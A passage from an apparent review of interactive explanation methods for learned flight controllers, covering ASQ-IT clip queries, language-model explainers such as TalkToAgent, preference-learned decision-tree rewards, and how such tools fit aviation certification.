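The HIGHLIGHTS group began with better ideas than the ASQ-IT group. Four of the five included the right trigger among their first suggestions, but three of them later dropped it for a vaguer answer. They had to wait for a relevant clip to turn up, whereas people using ASQ-IT could call up the situation they suspected, as well as similar situations without the suspected trigger. One ASQ-IT user first thought the car was trying to catch up with faster traffic and ended with the exact answer.

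These results are only suggestive because there were so few participants. The scoring may also explain part of the HIGHLIGHTS group's fall. Participants who gave several first ideas got two points if one of them was right, but everyone had to choose a single final answer.

The planted fault also suited the menus, because users could select both parts of its trigger, the lane and the position relative to another car. If the car had instead changed its behaviour above a certain speed, nobody could have asked for the right clips, even though speed was one of the things that people in the first study most wanted to specify. An expert who writes the menus for a pitch controller could leave out air temperature for the same reason that the designers never tested it.

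Users can miss a rare failure even with a well-chosen query. ASQ-IT showed up to four randomly chosen clips at a time. If one matching flight in 20 ends badly, four clips have a 19% chance of including one, and 30 clips have a 79% chance. A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret, because the agent may avoid the situation or the simulation may never have produced it. One participant thought a query would make the car attempt a manoeuvre, and the experimenter had to explain that it only searched existing recordings.

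### Asking in ordinary language

Few pilots want to write temporal logic, even by choosing from menus. In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) used a language model to explain an agent from its observed states and actions, and let users ask for clarification or pose "what if" questions. They report that the explanations were as helpful as those of a human domain expert. But a helpful explanation can still be false, and this approach relies on the language model representing the agent correctly. *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (2024) treats that ability as something to test before language models are used to mediate between agents and the people who deal with them.

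Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, give the language model a narrower job. It chooses an explanation tool, and the tool examines the policy. Their agent controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks, and has to keep two of the tanks at set levels. A language model called the coordinator reads the user's question and calls one of five tools:

| The user asks | What the tool does |
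|---|---|
| Which measurements mattered? | Divides the credit for the action among the measurements, using a form of SHAP |
| What does the agent expect to gain? | Simulates the future and splits the reward by type and by time |
| What if the pump had run at 2.5 volts for a while? | Simulates that action over the chosen period |
| What if the agent had been more cautious? | Smooths or exaggerates its actions and simulates the result |
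| What if a simple on-off controller had run the pumps? | Writes a program for that controller and simulates it |

Another language model, the explainer, then describes the resulting charts in words.

To test the coordinator, Kim and colleagues generated 90 questions, repeated the experiment ten times and counted how often it chose the right type of tool. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right 97.5% of the time when its instructions included a few examples and 96.6% without them. The smallest model they tried was right 88.7% of the time with examples and 85.0% without. All 90 questions belonged to one of the five types, so the test didn't measure how often the coordinator recognises a question that none of its tools can answer. A pilot might well ask such a question, for example whether the agent has ever trained in ice.

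Choosing the right tool doesn't guarantee that the tool answers what the user meant. For "cautious" and "aggressive", the system changes the original actions with a single number, $\alpha$:

$$a_t^{\text{new}}=a_{t-1}^{\text{new}}+\alpha\left(a_t^{\text{old}}-a_{t-1}^{\text{new}}\right)$$

Suppose the pitch controller's elevator command jumps from 0 to 1 degree and stays there. With $\alpha=0.3$, the cautious version commands 0.3, 0.51 and 0.66 degrees over the next three steps. With $\alpha=1.5$, the aggressive version commands 1.5, 0.75 and 1.13. Changing the command gradually is a sensible meaning of "cautious" for water pumps, but a pilot who asks for a more cautious recovery from a stall probably means one that keeps a larger margin of speed, which may require moving the elevator sooner and further. The reply would then accurately simulate a recovery the pilot didn't ask about.

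When the system writes a new controller, the code may fail to run or may do something the user didn't ask for. A separate language model checks the controller, and another suggests repairs. Kim and colleagues tested ten requests seven times each, with up to ten attempts per request, and found that the repair step reduced the number of attempts and failures. But the model that checks whether the controller matches the request could misread the request in the same way as the model that wrote the controller.

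A fluent answer can most easily depart from the policy in the final description. The explainer's instructions describe the tanks and require it to relate the charts to how the system works. Instructions for an aircraft explainer would similarly include the fact that pilots lower the nose to regain speed. If SHAP showed that altitude had the greatest effect on an elevator command, the explainer might add that the controller was protecting the aircraft near the ground. Most pilots would find that convincing, but SHAP shows only that altitude mattered. In Lemos's controller, altitude also determined whether the agent's rewards were multiplied by ten. The added reason would be a rationalisation that persuades users without describing the agent, even though the chart beside it is genuine.

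Kim and colleagues themselves judged the explanations and did not test them with process operators or other users. A useful test would include some charts that contradict what an expert would expect, to see whether the explainer reports what is in the chart or what usually happens in such a plant.

A language model could also fill in ASQ-IT's menus from a typed request. Amitai and colleagues suggest this as future work, but warn that it would lose the structure the menus impose. It seems safer for end users because they could check the completed menus before the search, and the answer would be a recording of the agent rather than prose that might embellish what it did.

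### Teaching an agent what good flying looks like

Users who want to correct a badly flying controller will find it difficult to say how, because experts often recognise good handling without being able to define it. In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) instead show an expert two simulated flights by a fast jet and ask only which is better. A program uses many such choices to learn a reward function in the form of a decision tree, and an agent then tries to earn that reward. The expert compares the agent's new flights, and the cycle repeats.

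The program assumes that the expert usually prefers the flight with the higher total reward, $G$, but sometimes makes mistakes:

$$P(\text{prefers } j \text{ to } i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{(G_i-G_j)/\beta}}$$

A larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. The program first scores each flight to fit the expert's choices. It then builds a tree that divides flight conditions into groups with rules such as "altitude below 50". Each group is a leaf of the tree and gets a reward based on the scores of the flights that passed through it.

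Suppose three flights of 20 steps have scores of −20, −40 and −100, or −1, −2 and −5 per step. They spend zero, two and eight steps below an altitude of 50. The reward for the leaf covering altitudes below 50 is the average per-step score over those ten steps, (2 × −2 + 8 × −5) / 10 = −4.4. Finally, the program chooses the rules that best reproduce the expert's preferences and removes those that add little.

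An expert can read the resulting tree. The best tree for chasing another jet had 17 leaves. It had correctly learned to penalise flying below an altitude of 50, but it had not learned that the ideal distance from the other jet was 20, because none of its rules used a distance below 43.3. An expert could also trace a penalty to its source. Bewley and colleagues traced the low reward for flying too low to 49 comparisons, and in all of them the evaluator had preferred the flight that stayed higher. For a single flight, the tree can show which rule applied at each second and how it affected the score, which might help a trainee pilot review a manoeuvre.

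The tree learns from correlations, so it can penalise the wrong feature. If bad flights also tended to be fast, a high-speed leaf would get a low reward even if speed did no harm. The chase tree used some measurements that played no part in the evaluator's judgement. An expert reading the tree could notice such an error and, in the speed example, compare more flights that differ only in speed. Bewley and colleagues changed their trees only by collecting more preferences, but their agent plans each action by simulating the next ten steps and scoring them with the current tree. An edited rule should therefore affect the next action, without the retraining that Lemos's agent would normally need. However, the planner chose about one action per second, and the pitch controllers discussed earlier need to act far more often.

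No pilot took part in the experiments. The "expert" was a formula that the researchers had written for each task, and it compared flights by adding up its own scores. This let them measure how much an agent lost by learning from preferences instead of from the formula directly. On the scale below, 0 is as good as an agent that used the formula, and 1 is as bad as random actions:

| Task | Neural-network reward | Readable tree |
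|---|---|---|
| Following a straight path | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chasing another jet | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Approaching a runway | 0.014 | 0.050 |

These are medians of ten runs, each with 1,000 preferences over 200 flights. Making the reward readable reduced performance slightly. The best chase tree's rewards had a correlation of 0.903 with the formula's. The agent still dropped below the altitude limit in eight of 500 flights, even though the tree penalised this heavily, so a correct reward does not guarantee correct flying.

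The method also worked when the formula gave the wrong preference in up to about a fifth of comparisons. Real experts could differ from the formula in ways that are harder for the method to handle. The formulas used only measurements that were among the 30 available to the tree, whereas a pilot might dislike a flight for a reason that none of them capture. Pilots may also disagree with each other, so Bewley and colleagues suggest learning a separate tree for each expert and comparing the trees.

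Letting users correct a system may not make them trust it more. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Wondimu, Visser and Buche, 2022) cites work by Honeycutt and colleagues in which giving feedback could lower people's trust in a model and their impression of its accuracy, whether or not the accuracy improved. This may be because people who look for mistakes remember them.

### Before, during and after a flight

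Most of these methods are best used on the ground. The computer answers an ASQ-IT query in two seconds, but people needed about six queries on average to test their ideas about the faulty car, and Amitai and colleagues describe one participant who took eight minutes. Certifiers and pilots in training have that time. They can also ask for new simulations when a query finds nothing, and report any fault to the designers before the controller is used to carry passengers. Preference learning is also best done on the ground, because a thousand comparisons should be made at the design stage.

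A pilot with seconds to act can at most press a button to get the reason for the controller's current command. In cruise, there might be time to ask what the controller would do if an engine failed. Even then, people ask only about what occurs to them. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) names proactivity as one of three pillars of truthful explanation, and it is useful in the cockpit. If a controller is holding the nose up to compensate for ice, the pilot should see that without having to ask.

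After an incident, an investigator can question the controller at leisure, provided the recordings are complete enough to rerun it.

Users can question an agent without changing it. ASQ-IT searches old recordings, and van der Waa and colleagues' method simulates an alternative while the agent's own policy stays the same. This is the usual reply to the objection that interactivity is a problem in aviation, where a certified system must not change in use because its test results would go out of date.

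The reply is right about the controller but leaves out the interface. A wrong answer that leads a pilot to take over changes the flight as surely as a faulty elevator command would. If the answers come from a language model whose supplier updates it every few months, they can change while the controller stays frozen. The manufacturer would have to freeze and test the interface too, and prevent it from sending commands to the controls.

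Certification also allows some correction in flight. Pilots already change what a conventional autopilot does by choosing a new altitude or speed, and this doesn't count as altering the certified design because the engineers tested the range of settings. A learned controller could similarly offer a choice between gentle and brisk handling, if both had been tested. Corrections beyond the tested settings would have to wait until after the flight. Designers could then use the pilot's complaint as one more comparison when retraining the controller, which would need new tests before it flew again.
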